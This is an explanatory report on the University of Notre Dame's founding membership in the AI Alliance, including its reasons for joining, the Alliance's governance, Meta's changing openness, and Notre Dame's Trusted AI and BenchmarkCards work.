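# The University of Notre Dame as a Founding Member of the AI Alliance

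## The AI Alliance and what founding membership meant

The University of Notre Dame was among the first organisations to join the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched the coalition on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations. In the headline of its launch announcement, the AI Alliance named Notre Dame among its "Founding Members and Collaborators", along with AMD, CERN, NASA, Yale and others. Founding members have no known special powers. By mid-2026 the coalition had grown to 205 organisations in 29 countries, according to *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, Stony Brook University's invitation to an executive briefing.

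### Open and closed models

The Alliance exists because AI developers disagree about how much of a model to share. A language model turns its input into numbers and runs a very long calculation on them, using billions of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program shows the model huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to bring the output closer to the desired one. When training ends, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, the design of the calculation and enough computing power can run the model.

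The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), so the developer can turn a customer away, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and change the model's behaviour by training it further. Meta released an open-weight model with 816 billion weights on 15 October 2026, and its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model running on two Apple desktop computers.

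The developer of a fully open-source model publishes the training code and the training data, or at least a detailed account of the data, along with the weights. The licence lets people use and modify the model for any purpose. Outsiders can then examine what went into the model and, if they have the money, rebuild it, which they can't do with the weights alone. Muse Spark Open is only open-weight, since Meta attached "limited commercial terms" to its licence.

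People in the industry often use "open source" for both kinds, and the Alliance has never been strict about the difference. Its launch announcement included Llama 2, Meta's main model in 2023, among the open models its members had created, although Meta had not released the model's training data.

### The launch

The full list in the announcement ran to 57 names, with IBM and Meta included. It took in chip makers such as AMD and Intel, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the Cleveland Clinic, two US government science agencies and 18 universities. The AI Alliance set out six objectives for this group:

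- build benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools;
- advance open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to many uses, including multilingual and scientific ones;
- support the software that lets AI run on a wider range of specialised chips;
- support AI skills and exploratory research, with a part for academics and students;
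- produce educational material for the public and for policymakers about benefits, risks and regulation;
- start initiatives and events that encourage safe open development.

Member organisations were to pursue these aims through working groups staffed by their own people. The founders also promised a governing board and a technical oversight committee to set standards and guidelines for the projects. None of these bodies existed at launch. The AI Alliance announced the first two working groups, on safety and trust tools and on policy advocacy, in February 2024, along with a second batch of members.

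The founders presented the Alliance as an alternative to closed development. The University of Notre Dame's news release repeated the Alliance's criticism of "a small number of companies with a closed, proprietary vision" for the industry. The passage named no companies, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which did not release the weights of their leading models, were all missing from the launch list. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was milder, saying that the shared tools would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". As far as the launch terms show, members did not have to release anything openly to join, and the question was barely relevant to Notre Dame, which had no large model of its own.

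### What "founding member" meant

The launch announcement did not distinguish members from collaborators. Its headline used both words, and its list of organisations was headed "Partners and collaborators". In statements supplied for the launch, AMD, the Cleveland Clinic, Imperial College London and Red Hat called themselves founding members, while Jeffrey Rhoads, Notre Dame's vice president for research, and Yale's dean of engineering used "founding partner". The director of the US National Science Foundation spoke only of partnering with the Alliance through a government pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI resources. No published rule defined "partner" or "member", so there is little reason to read much into Rhoads's choice between them.

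Organisations that joined later also used the label. The University at Buffalo's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024) reported that Buffalo was one of 28 additional members announced that February, two months after the launch. In the same article, Jinjun Xiong, who directs the university's AI institute, said Buffalo was proud to take part "as a founding member". Notre Dame has a stronger claim to the title because it was a member from the first day, but Buffalo's use of it suggests that the title indicates only roughly when a member joined and gives little information about its rights.

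Dartmouth College's experience helps to explain the looseness. Dartmouth was also on the December list, and its provost, David Kotz, said in *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth’s entry into AI Alliance*, an article in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, that much of the Alliance's early work went into formalising the partnership itself. One question still open was "What are the rights and responsibilities of every member of the group?" At least one founding university had therefore joined before the terms of membership were settled. Dartmouth's invitation also came informally, when an IBM staff member who had once done research there contacted an engineering professor, George Cybenko. The administration reviewed the invitation and accepted. Cybenko told the newspaper that the partners would eventually identify areas of common interest. There is no public record of how Notre Dame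 received its own invitation.

Later written terms show what ordinary membership involves. Since 2025 the Alliance has consisted of two non-profit bodies, one for research and education and one for industry advocacy. In January 2026 the Alliance was telling prospective members that the research body charged no fee but expected each organisation to give time, talent or other resources to at least one working group or project. The Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance* uses softer wording, describing a "general consensus" that members take an active part in a focus area or project or support the community. Neither version mentions a minimum number of hours or a penalty for not contributing.

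The advocacy body does charge annual dues, which in January 2026 ranged from $1,250 for a company with fewer than 100 staff to $50,000 for one with more than 1,000. An "anchor member", admitted by invitation only, paid $75,000 and received a seat on the committee that steers the Alliance's programme. By July the AI Alliance was advertising new tiers that give Platinum members a seat on a policy steering committee and Gold members a vote for that committee. The published terms give votes and reserved seats only to organisations that pay for them, and no tier gives an organisation anything for having joined in 2023.

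Only organisations can be members of the AI Alliance, and its *Join our community* describes applications as "by invitation only". But anyone can sign up for a working group, according to the Alliance's help pages. A Notre Dame researcher could therefore have joined a project whether or not the university was a member, so one researcher's presence in a project is weak evidence that the university had committed anything to it.

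### From a coalition to two non-profits

For its first year and a half, the Alliance had no legal form of its own. On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two bodies, a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(6), which are categories in the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charitable, scientific or educational organisation, and gifts to it are usually tax-deductible. A 501(c)(6) is a trade association, which promotes an industry's common interests and may lobby for them freely. The AI Alliance now calls the research and education body the AI Alliance Community and the trade body the AI Alliance Association. The announcement described both as registered, but in November 2026 a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* still listed the Community's application for 501(c)(3) recognition as pending with the tax authorities.

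Each body has a board of directors, and the boards have changed a good deal since the announcement.

| Date | Community board, 501(c)(3) | Association board, 501(c)(6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Anthony Annunziata (IBM) and an unnamed Meta representative as co-chairs; Jose Plehn (BrightQuery), Greg Lindahl (Common Crawl), Rebecca Weiss (MLCommons), an unnamed ETH Zurich representative | Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative as co-chairs; Christopher Nguyen (Aitomatic), Sean Hughes (ServiceNow) |
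| April 2026 | Annunziata, Plehn, Lindahl, Weiss; Meta and ETH Zurich seats "to be announced" | Annunziata, Nguyen, Hughes; Meta seat "to be announced" |
| June 2026 | Annunziata, Plehn, Lindahl, Weiss, Nguyen | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
| November 2026 | Nguyen, Yann LeCun (AMI Labs), Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | No names listed |

Notre Dame appears on none of these lists. The only university with a reserved seat was ETH Zurich in Switzerland. That seat was gone by June 2026, and the Alliance had never named anyone to fill it.

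A programme steering committee below the boards oversees projects and has representatives from 20 member organisations. The Alliance did not name the 20 when it announced the new structure. Biographies on the April 2026 version of the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page list Hughes and Nguyen as committee members, which accounts for two of the organisations, ServiceNow and Aitomatic. Notre Dame could be among the rest, but there is no public evidence that it is.

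### Meta's changed position

Meta is probably still a co-founder and member of the AI Alliance in good standing, but there is little evidence that it still co-leads it. Its seats on both boards were empty ten months after incorporation, and by June 2026 the Alliance listed no Meta seat on either. No one working at Meta appears on any of the four board lists. IBM's Annunziata was still on both boards in June but had left the Community's by November, according to the later version of the AI Alliance's *Leadership*. LeCun, who joined that board in the meantime, is a former Meta scientist who now chairs his own start-up. Meta does not seem to have announced a withdrawal, and the Association still listed it as a member in July.

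Meta's practice with its own models changed over the same period. It had built its AI reputation on the Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. On 8 April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. Fortune (2026) judged Muse Spark more proprietary than rivals' paid products because outsiders could at first use it only through Meta's apps or a private preview for selected partners. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions.

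Meta has partly done so. In August it released a smaller model with 30 billion weights, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) described as open source, and in October it released Muse Spark Open. Three days before the October release, it had introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as the company's "most capable models". Keverenge (2026), in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, reported that customers could get Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding product, but Wonder Full only by subscribing to the coding product. Meta still publishes the weights of large and capable models, but it appears to keep its best ones closed. When Notre Dame joined the coalition in December 2023, Meta, one of its two lead companies, released the weights of its flagship models, which it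 no longer does.

### Project Tapestry

On the same day that Meta introduced its closed model, the AI Alliance (2026) launched Project Tapestry, its most ambitious project so far. The project aims to train an open model jointly across many institutions and countries, with LeCun as chief science advisor. His case for it begins with the fact that a few companies still choose the data and design of open-weight models. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* quotes him as saying, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

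The method is a form of federated training. Each partner receives a copy of a shared base model and trains it on its own computers with its own data. It then sends back the changed weights, but never the sensitive data. The project merges all the partners' weights into an improved base model and returns it to them for another round. Any partner may also build a version that it fully owns, which the Alliance calls a "sovereign derivative".

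The first test, Milestone Zero, ended on 1 September 2026. BharatGen, an Indian AI initiative, and Monash University in Australia took part, with four sites across India, Australia and the United States exchanging weights while all the training data stayed where it was. The AI Alliance published the failures along with the successes:

- With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse.
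- The Indian site had more computing power and a faster network than the Australian one. It got through its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner, so it learned little from the exchange.
- When one site dropped off the network, the others carried on training with the last update they had.
- Further training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

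This shows that exchanging weights works between a handful of sites, but it is a long way from a model that could compete with the leading ones. The Alliance planned a small model, trained from scratch, for the end of 2026. A full-scale effort would come no earlier than summer 2027, if the Alliance can find the computing power, data and money.

The Alliance names BharatGen, Monash, Stony Brook University and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic as the members of the Tapestry consortium, with OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile industry body GSMA joining for the next stage. Notre Dame is not part of the consortium. The university probably still belongs to the Alliance, since there is no sign that it left, but this is unconfirmed because no complete list of the 200 or so current members appears to be public.

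## Why Notre Dame said it joined

The University of Notre Dame gave its reasons for joining in a news release about the launch. Its president, the Rev. John Jenkins, spoke about ethics. Jeffrey Rhoads, the vice president for research, spoke about where useful technology comes from and what the university's researchers stood to gain. There seems to be no fuller public account of the decision, and the university may have had other reasons that it didn't publish.

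### Ethics and the common good

Jenkins said that AI carries both "the promise of serving the common good and the threat of undermining it", and that people must therefore address the ethical questions about AI alongside the technical ones. He said Notre Dame had long studied the ethics of science and technology and could "lend a distinctive voice and perspective" to the discussion through the Alliance.

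"Common good" is a term from Catholic social teaching, and Notre Dame is a Catholic university. The term roughly means the social conditions that allow everyone to live well, both as individuals and in groups. A technology that makes a country richer on average can still harm the common good if it shuts some people out of work or public life. Jenkins did not define the term, but the university regularly uses it to describe its purpose, and its ethics institute has the phrase in its name.

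If Jenkins was right, Notre Dame had a good reason to be in contact with the people who build AI. But his argument is not a reason to prefer the builders of open models. The most capable models in December 2023 were closed, so an ethicist who wanted to influence the most advanced AI might have done better to approach OpenAI or Google.

Jenkins would have needed another premise to get from ethics to openness. He could have argued that control of AI by a few companies is itself bad for the common good, in line with several popes' warnings about concentrated economic power. He could also have argued that outsiders can't judge a model properly unless they can examine it, but he made neither argument. Someone with the same concern for the common good could also oppose releasing models openly, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

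### Research and access

Rhoads said that the technologies that matter most will come from "an inclusive, interdisciplinary innovation ecosystem". He also said that Notre Dame's engineers, data scientists and ethicists could work with AI labs around the world and with the companies that bring new technology to users. He called this an "unprecedented opportunity" for faculty and students to help steer innovation.

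The general claim is the closest either man came to arguing for openness. But Rhoads seems to have meant that many disciplines and kinds of institution should work together, which they can do on a closed model if its owner agrees.

The practical claim is a better reason to join this coalition in particular, because the Alliance offered contact with chip makers, software companies and other universities at once. But its working groups did not exist yet, so Rhoads was predicting that opportunity.

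### The argument for openness

Neither Jenkins nor Rhoads used the word "open" in his statement. The case against closed development in the release comes from the Alliance, which the university quoted criticizing companies with a "closed, proprietary vision" and hoping that a diverse group of partners would make AI "better reflect the needs and the complexity of our societies". The university added no argument of its own to either passage. Quoting them without objection lent them some support, but much less than arguing for them would have.

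Officials at other member universities were more direct. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that open innovation "levels the playing field, allowing everyone to share in the benefits". Her argument about fair distribution would have suited Jenkins's theme well. Jinjun Xiong of the University at Buffalo attributed the recent surge of interest in AI to "the power of open research" and close collaboration with industry. Dartmouth (2023) presented its membership as deepening its commitment to open science and ethical AI.

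These were all short publicity statements, and it would be a mistake to read too much into the wording of any one. Still, the reasons Notre Dame gave are little evidence of what it thought of open models, and not enough to count the university as an advocate for them.

### Earlier commitments

Notre Dame said that joining the Alliance built on its Strategic Framework, a plan for the next decade that it had announced on 30 August 2023, about three months before the Alliance launched. More than 700 faculty, staff and leaders had contributed to the plan over more than two years.

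Membership of the Alliance closely fitted the plan's programme for ethics, which was one of its research priorities. *Strengthening foundations*, the chapter that covers ethics, names AI, bioethics and ethical investing among the challenges that students should have a chance to confront. It calls for more leading ethicists with a public voice, major public events and partnerships with industry, and gives the university's "current collaboration with IBM" as an example of such a partnership. It also describes a public worried that science and technology "risk outrunning our capacity to mount considered responses".

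The same chapter suggests that Jenkins's "distinctive voice" was partly an ambition. The planners admitted that the university's reputation for the study of ethics was stronger than its work justified, although they saw strengths in theology, philosophy and some applied fields, including technology ethics. They decided to build up that work. The university set up an ethics initiative under the philosopher Meghan Sullivan that September, according to *Provost McGreevy outlines 10-year strategic framework in town hall* (2023), an article in the student newspaper, The Observer.

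The plan was vaguer about computing. Another chapter, *Science and engineering for a world in need*, named data and computational science as an area for investment but said it was "not yet clear" how the university should bring its scattered departments and institutes closer together. Notre Dame has since created a campus-wide Data, AI, and Computing Initiative. Neither the passage on ethics nor the one on computing discusses the choice between open and closed models.

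Notre Dame's interest in AI ethics was older than the plan. In June 2021 it began Trusted AI, a research and training project with a US Navy laboratory, Indiana University and Purdue University. The US Department of Defense paid for the project, according to Miller's *NSWC Crane, IU, Notre Dame, and Purdue team up* (2021). In October 2022 the university hosted a summit on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge that began at the Vatican. Notre Dame and seven other universities were due to sign a commitment there to promote ethics in AI, according to The Observer's *Notre Dame hosts Rome Call for AI Ethics summit* (2022). One of the speakers was Betsy Greytok, IBM's vice president for ethics and policy. This history makes it easier to believe that Jenkins's concern was sincere.

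### The Technology Ethics Lab and IBM

When the AI Alliance launched, IBM had been paying for ethics research at Notre Dame for more than three years. The two announced the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab on 30 June 2020, and IBM committed $20 million to it over ten years (Gibbons, 2020, *Notre Dame, IBM launch Tech Ethics Lab*). The lab was to do applied research on the ethics of AI, machine learning and quantum computing, and to promote ethical uses of them in business and government. The lab's *About Us* page also gives a motive for industry, saying that new technologies risked losing the public's trust and that "Industry must prove to the world that we can be responsible" with them.

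IBM shares control of the lab with Notre Dame. Each supplies a co-director and half of the steering committee that governs it. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* lists three committee members from Notre Dame (Sullivan, Rhoads and David Go, a vice president) and three from IBM (Greytok, Jeffrey Welser of IBM Research and Nick Fehring, a finance executive). The lab began as a separate unit within the university's Technology Ethics Center. By January 2025 it belonged to the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good, according to *2024 CFP Projects* (2025), the programme for a forum the lab held that month. Rhoads was on the committee by then, but it is unclear whether he was already on it in December 2023, when he spoke for the university about the Alliance.

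In its December release, the university did not mention the lab or IBM's money, although it may have been alluding to the lab when it listed "applied technology ethics" among its strengths. By contrast, when the University of Illinois's engineering college, Grainger Engineering, announced its own membership, it described IBM as a long-time partner and named their joint institute, a $200 million investment. IBM had similar ties with many universities. Darío Gil, then the head of IBM's research lab, said the company had committed about $100 million to AI research at universities over five years (Weiss, 2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*).

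No known source gives the IBM relationship as Notre Dame's motive for joining. The relationship may well explain why the university was on the first list of members, especially since Dartmouth's invitation came through an IBM employee, but it explains less well why Notre Dame accepted. IBM had promised the lab's funding in 2020, and there is no sign that any of it depended on joining the Alliance. The university may have wanted to please a major funder, but this is speculation.

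### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

Two months after the launch, Notre Dame joined another large AI coalition, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and gave more specific reasons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and standards, had formed the consortium in response to an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. It brought together more than 200 companies, universities and other bodies to work out how to test AI systems for risk.

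"To manage AI risks, we first have to measure and understand them," Rhoads said in the university's release, *Notre Dame joins consortium to support responsible artificial intelligence* (2024). He thought neither technologists nor government agencies could do this alone, and he again connected the work to the common good. Nitesh Chawla, a computer scientist who directs the university's Lucy Family Institute for Data and Society, said the consortium would give special attention to "dual-use foundation models", which he described as advanced systems with a wide variety of purposes. The executive order used the term more narrowly, for large general-purpose models that could be very good at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Chawla expected better measurement to show the risks and benefits of such models, so that researchers could give companies sounder advice.

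In *Notre Dame joins consortium to develop safe artificial intelligence*, an article in the student newspaper The Observer, Chawla complained that AI had no industry standards and that developers and users were often not in the same room. "We often feel like we are building the plane as we are flying it," he said. He wanted the university to have a say, and members of his team had already attended a meeting on red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults.

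Jenkins's reasons for joining the Alliance would have applied equally well to the consortium. The need for better measurement of AI, for example, is an obvious reason to join a group run by a measurement agency. The consortium's members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as IBM and Meta, so Notre Dame was evidently willing to work with both open and closed developers. It probably joined the Alliance mainly to have a part in how AI develops, and less because it believed models should be open, although the two motives are compatible.

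MeriTalk reported that NIST turned the consortium into the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026, about a year after the government renamed its parent body, the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI. Some of its original purpose survives in its six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and one on tools for assessing AI's risks. In July NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening.

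Notre Dame was still a member of the consortium on 20 October 2026, when NIST last updated its list. The list had shrunk to about 190 organisations, from the more than 280 NIST once counted. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay, so the university appears to have signed it. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement allows members to describe their part in the consortium only in set wording, and NIST wants to review any opinion article before it is published. Notre Dame could therefore be doing a good deal of work there without the public hearing about it.

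## What Notre Dame has contributed

Notre Dame would have produced AI research without joining any coalition, so a project's date alone does not connect it to the AI Alliance. The connection depends on where people did the work and who adopted it afterwards. The Alliance can fairly claim credit for work done in its working groups. If a working group adopted work done elsewhere, the university contributed to the Alliance, but membership did not produce the work. Credit for work done with IBM or another member outside any working group belongs to that partnership.

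Two pieces of Notre Dame's work have some connection with the Alliance. An Alliance working group included the Trusted AI project in a guide to AI safety, and researchers from Notre Dame and IBM developed BenchmarkCards outside the Alliance. No Notre Dame researchers are known to have done a project within a working group.

### The Trust and Safety group and its guide

The Trust and Safety Working Group was one of the Alliance's first two working groups. In 2025 the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* listed Joe Spisak of Meta and Dean Wampler of IBM as co-leads, with half-hour meetings every second Thursday. Besides the guide, the group has surveyed members about safety, begun classifying the tests AI systems need, and looked at which risks matter most in fields such as healthcare and finance.

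The group's guide introduces AI safety to software engineers, product managers and business leaders who are new to it. According to the AI Alliance's *How to Contribute to the AI Trust and Safety User Guide* (2024), the first version came out on 20 May 2024 and version 1.4.0 on 23 November 2025. Most of the guide's substance is in a part that presents other organisations' approaches, including NIST's risk framework, Meta's safety research, the Mozilla Foundation's guidance and a set of safety benchmarks from the industry body MLCommons.

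The same part includes the Trusted AI Frameworks Project, a branch of Trusted AI. The front page of the AI Alliance's *AI Trust and Safety User Guide* describes it as research "from an academic and armed forces collaboration" and does not mention Notre Dame. *Getting started with AI trust and safety*, which the Alliance used to introduce the guide to the public, names the other four approaches "and others", so Trusted AI was either one of those others or added later.

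It is unclear who wrote the guide's entry on the project. The Alliance credits much of this part of the guide to the organisations it covers, which also hold the copyright, so the project's own researchers, possibly at Notre Dame, may have written the entry. The AI Alliance's *Exploring AI Trust and Safety* adds only that many of the experts behind the various approaches are Alliance members.

### Trusted AI

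Trusted AI, the university's project with a US Navy laboratory, began two and a half years before the Alliance. Indiana University and Notre Dame led the technical work and Purdue University managed the consortium, according to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by a scientist at the Navy laboratory (Husted, 2022). Congress had added $5 million to the defence budget for the work.

In 2023 the University of Notre Dame named Christopher Sweet, of its Center for Research Computing, as the lead investigator. His colleague Paul Brenner worked with ten undergraduates on tools to find out why a Navy mission or weapon had failed when there was more data than anyone could read. Adam Czajka, a computer scientist, trained AI to recognise fake images by imitating human perception. Charles Vardeman took over the Frameworks Project in its second year, as he recounts in *Reflections on Trusted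 AI Frameworks after two years* (2023). The project was meant to combine tools from the other projects with existing software so that Navy engineers could use them together.

The researchers judge an AI system on six dimensions of trust:

- **Explainability:** can people find out how the system reached its answer?
- **Safety and robustness:** does it work in real conditions as well as in the laboratory?
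- **Fairness:** does it avoid repeating patterns of discrimination?
- **Privacy:** does it keep the data it uses confidential?
- **Environmental well-being:** can developers build and train it without much environmental harm?
- **Accountability and auditability:** is it clear who is responsible, and can someone check that the system works as it should?

The university's news article credits the project with identifying these six values, but the TrustedAI research consortium's *Trusted AI* attributes them to a 2022 survey of trustworthy AI by Haochen Liu and colleagues. The project's own contribution was trying to build them into every stage of development, from collecting data to using the finished system. The researchers call this a "chain of trust" because a fault at one stage can undermine every later stage. For example, a model that learns from mislabelled data will be unreliable however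 carefully engineers test the code.

In *Expert Insights on Developing Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Frameworks*, Vardeman, Sweet and Brenner adapt ordinary software practice. Programmers commonly use Git, which keeps every past version of a project's files and records who changed what. Git handles huge files poorly, so their project added Data Version Control (DVC), a program that stores data sets and trained models elsewhere while Git tracks their versions. The method combines these records with automatic tests and a list of each system's components.

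Suppose, for example, that a Navy team has a model that reads maintenance reports and suggests why a part failed. The model does badly on reports from submarines, so the team collects 2,000 of them, labels them with the true causes and trains the model again. The change would then go through these steps:

1. The team saves the larger data set in DVC as a new version. In Git it saves a small file that points to that version, along with any changes to the training code.
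2. The team retrains the model. DVC stores the new weights, and the records link them to the exact code, data and settings that produced them.
3. A server automatically tests the code and then the model's behaviour. The tests might check that the model still handles reports from surface ships and that its answers do not reveal sailors' personal details. A failed test blocks the release.
4. The team updates the component list. A software bill of materials names each piece of software in the system, and an AI bill of materials adds the data sources and what the team did to the data. The submarine reports would appear here with their origin.
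5. The new model goes into use. If it starts giving bad answers, the team can restore the old version and compare the two sets of records to find out what changed.

This method is strongest on accountability, since an investigator could trace a bad answer to the data behind it. It does less for the other dimensions. Someone still has to decide what fair treatment means for a particular model and write a test for it, and even a perfect version history does not explain why a model gave an answer. Vardeman accepted that the usual automated tests were not designed for ethical questions. He thought good tests for those questions would need ethicists, social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers.

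An Alliance group adopted Trusted AI in the loose sense that it included the project in a guide, but there is no sign that the group uses the project's tools. Notre Dame shares credit for the project with its partners.

### BenchmarkCards

BenchmarkCards is a standard form for describing the benchmarks used to test language models. Four researchers at Notre Dame and three at IBM wrote the paper about it, *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024). The lead author, Anna Sokol, was a doctoral student at Notre Dame, and Nitesh Chawla was a co-author. A later version (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2025) appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

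The form is meant to help people choose the right test. Two well-known benchmarks, BBQ and RealToxicityPrompts, concern harmful social content. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions, while RealToxicityPrompts tests whether it writes abusive text. A social media company that wanted to reduce abuse would learn little from BBQ, and could wrongly conclude from a good score that its model was safe. The facts that would prevent this mistake are often scattered across a paper, a website and some code, or missing.

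A card has 30 fields in six groups, and the researchers give a card for BBQ as an example. A typical BBQ question describes an old man and a young man and asks which one has trouble with his phone. If the description doesn't make this clear, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the old man has probably relied on a stereotype. Other versions of the question supply the missing fact, to test whether the model will give an answer that contradicts the stereotype.

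| Part of the card | Fields | Main entries for BBQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark details | Name, overview, data type, domains, languages, similar benchmarks, resources | Bias Benchmark for Question Answering; text in English, with extensions to four other languages; similar to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs |
| Purpose and users | Goal, audience, tasks, limitations, out-of-scope uses | Measures social bias in question answering; covers only some kinds of bias, and US English |
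| Data | Source, size, format, annotation | 58,492 examples made from hand-written templates; crowd workers validated them |
| Methodology | Methods, metrics, calculation, interpretation, baseline results, validation | Accuracy and a bias score; a higher bias score means more reliance on stereotypes |
| Targeted risks | Risk categories, matching risks in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, demographic analysis, potential harm | Bias by age, gender, race, religion and other traits; a biased model may spread stereotypes |
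| Ethical and legal considerations | Privacy, data licence, consent, compliance with regulations | Invented data with no personal information; a licence that allows reuse with credit |

The example also shows how a card can mislead. It gives the bias score as the percentage of answers, leaving out "unknown", that match the stereotype. BBQ's creators, Alicia Parrish and colleagues, in fact double that share and subtract one:

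bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1

A model that picks the stereotyped answer half the time shows no overall leaning, so it scores 0 by this formula, but it scores 50% by the card's. For questions where the text doesn't settle the answer, Parrish and colleagues also multiply the result by the model's error rate. A reader who relied on the card alone could badly misread a published score.

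### The user study

To test the form, Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, draft 100 cards from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. They told it to write "N/A" wherever a paper lacked the information. They then asked two groups of people about the results.

One group consisted of ten benchmark users: six doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical-sales engineer. They worked in four countries and averaged five years' experience with AI. In remote interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they first described how they chose benchmarks and what they found difficult, then read a card and commented on it. A strong majority thought such cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks. More than half asked, unprompted, for sample questions and answers and for direct comparisons between similar benchmarks. One of them said, "From this card,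 I expect at least one example," but the published form still has no field for examples.

The researchers also emailed the benchmarks' creators and asked them to check the cards. Of the 25 who responded, 10 found everything correct or asked only for minor clarifications. The errors that creators reported included wrong data set sizes, poor descriptions of methods and risks that did not apply. Most of the creators liked the format, and the researchers concluded that they had largely confirmed the cards' accuracy. That seems too favourable when only 40% of them found the cards correct or nearly so. However, the errors are mainly evidence against automatic drafting, since a creator who filled in the same form by hand could avoid them.

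The study suggests that people like the cards, but nobody measured whether readers chose more suitable benchmarks with a card than without one. The sample was only ten people, and Sokol's interview script opened with the project's aim of helping researchers choose benchmarks better and faster, which may have encouraged favorable answers.

The researchers matched more than 130 existing benchmarks to published lists of AI risks and found many for bias but few for some other risks, such as the effect of AI on jobs. A full collection of cards would make such gaps easier to see, but the researchers admitted that they could not guarantee enough volunteers to keep the cards up to date.

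### Who can claim BenchmarkCards

The Technology Ethics Lab, which Notre Dame runs with IBM, supported BenchmarkCards. The Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's article *University of Notre Dame and IBM Research build tools for AI governance* names the project's leaders as Nuno Moniz, a Notre Dame researcher and former director of the lab, and Michael Hind and Elizabeth Daly of IBM. The article mentions that Notre Dame has belonged to the AI Alliance since 2023, but it does not call BenchmarkCards an Alliance project or say that any working group took part.

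BenchmarkCards is therefore work that Notre Dame did with IBM, an Alliance member, outside the Alliance. It is easy to mistake for an Alliance project because better benchmarks were among the Alliance's launch objectives. Contacts made through the Alliance may have helped the project, but Notre Dame and IBM already had a joint lab with its own money and staff, so they didn't need the Alliance to bring them together.

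### Later use of the cards

IBM built the cards into Risk Atlas Nexus, its open-source software for managing AI risks, now called AI Atlas Nexus. The paper *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user describes a planned use of AI, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. A language model then suggests likely risks from one of nine published lists, and the user reviews them. For a risk such as confabulation, where a model makes things up, the software shows a definition, ways to control the risk and benchmarks that test for it.

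The cards give the software a standard way to describe those benchmarks and connect them to risks. IBM, which helped invent the cards, has adopted the design and credits the BenchmarkCards paper for it in *BenchmarkMetadataCard*, part of the software's technical documentation. An online demonstration of the software had received more than 5,700 visits by the time of the 2026 paper, though that doesn't show how many people read a card or changed a decision because of one.

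IBM researchers next tried to reduce the work of writing cards. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes software that collects information about a benchmark from its paper and from online catalogues, then uses a language model to fill in the card. The software splits the card into single statements, searches the collected material for evidence on each, and scores each from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the evidence supports the statement, a score near 0 means the evidence contradicts it, and a score around 0.5 means the evidence is inconclusive. Statements with low scores go back to a language model or a person for correction.

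This check addresses the kind of error that benchmark creators found in the earlier drafts, but a card can pass it and still mislead. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions on Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass because the source supports that statement. The four researchers report no accuracy figures for the finished cards. All of them worked at IBM, so Notre Dame's contribution to this stage was the form itself.

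The cards reached a wider group in June 2026 through Evaluation Cards, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, which is separate from the AI Alliance. Benchmark cards describe a test, and Evaluation Cards add the scores that models got on it and the conditions under which it was run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) takes its benchmark descriptions unchanged from Auto-BenchmarkCard. EvalEval's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* lists the automatic cards and IBM's Risk Atlas among the project's foundations. Moniz is one of the paper's more than 40 authors, so Notre Dame also contributed directly, although it is unclear what he did.

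The project covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and it found reporting to be poor:

- In 96.5% of cases, a result lacked at least one basic setting that another researcher would need to reproduce it.
- The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the project looked for.
- For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so nobody could compare it with another party's.
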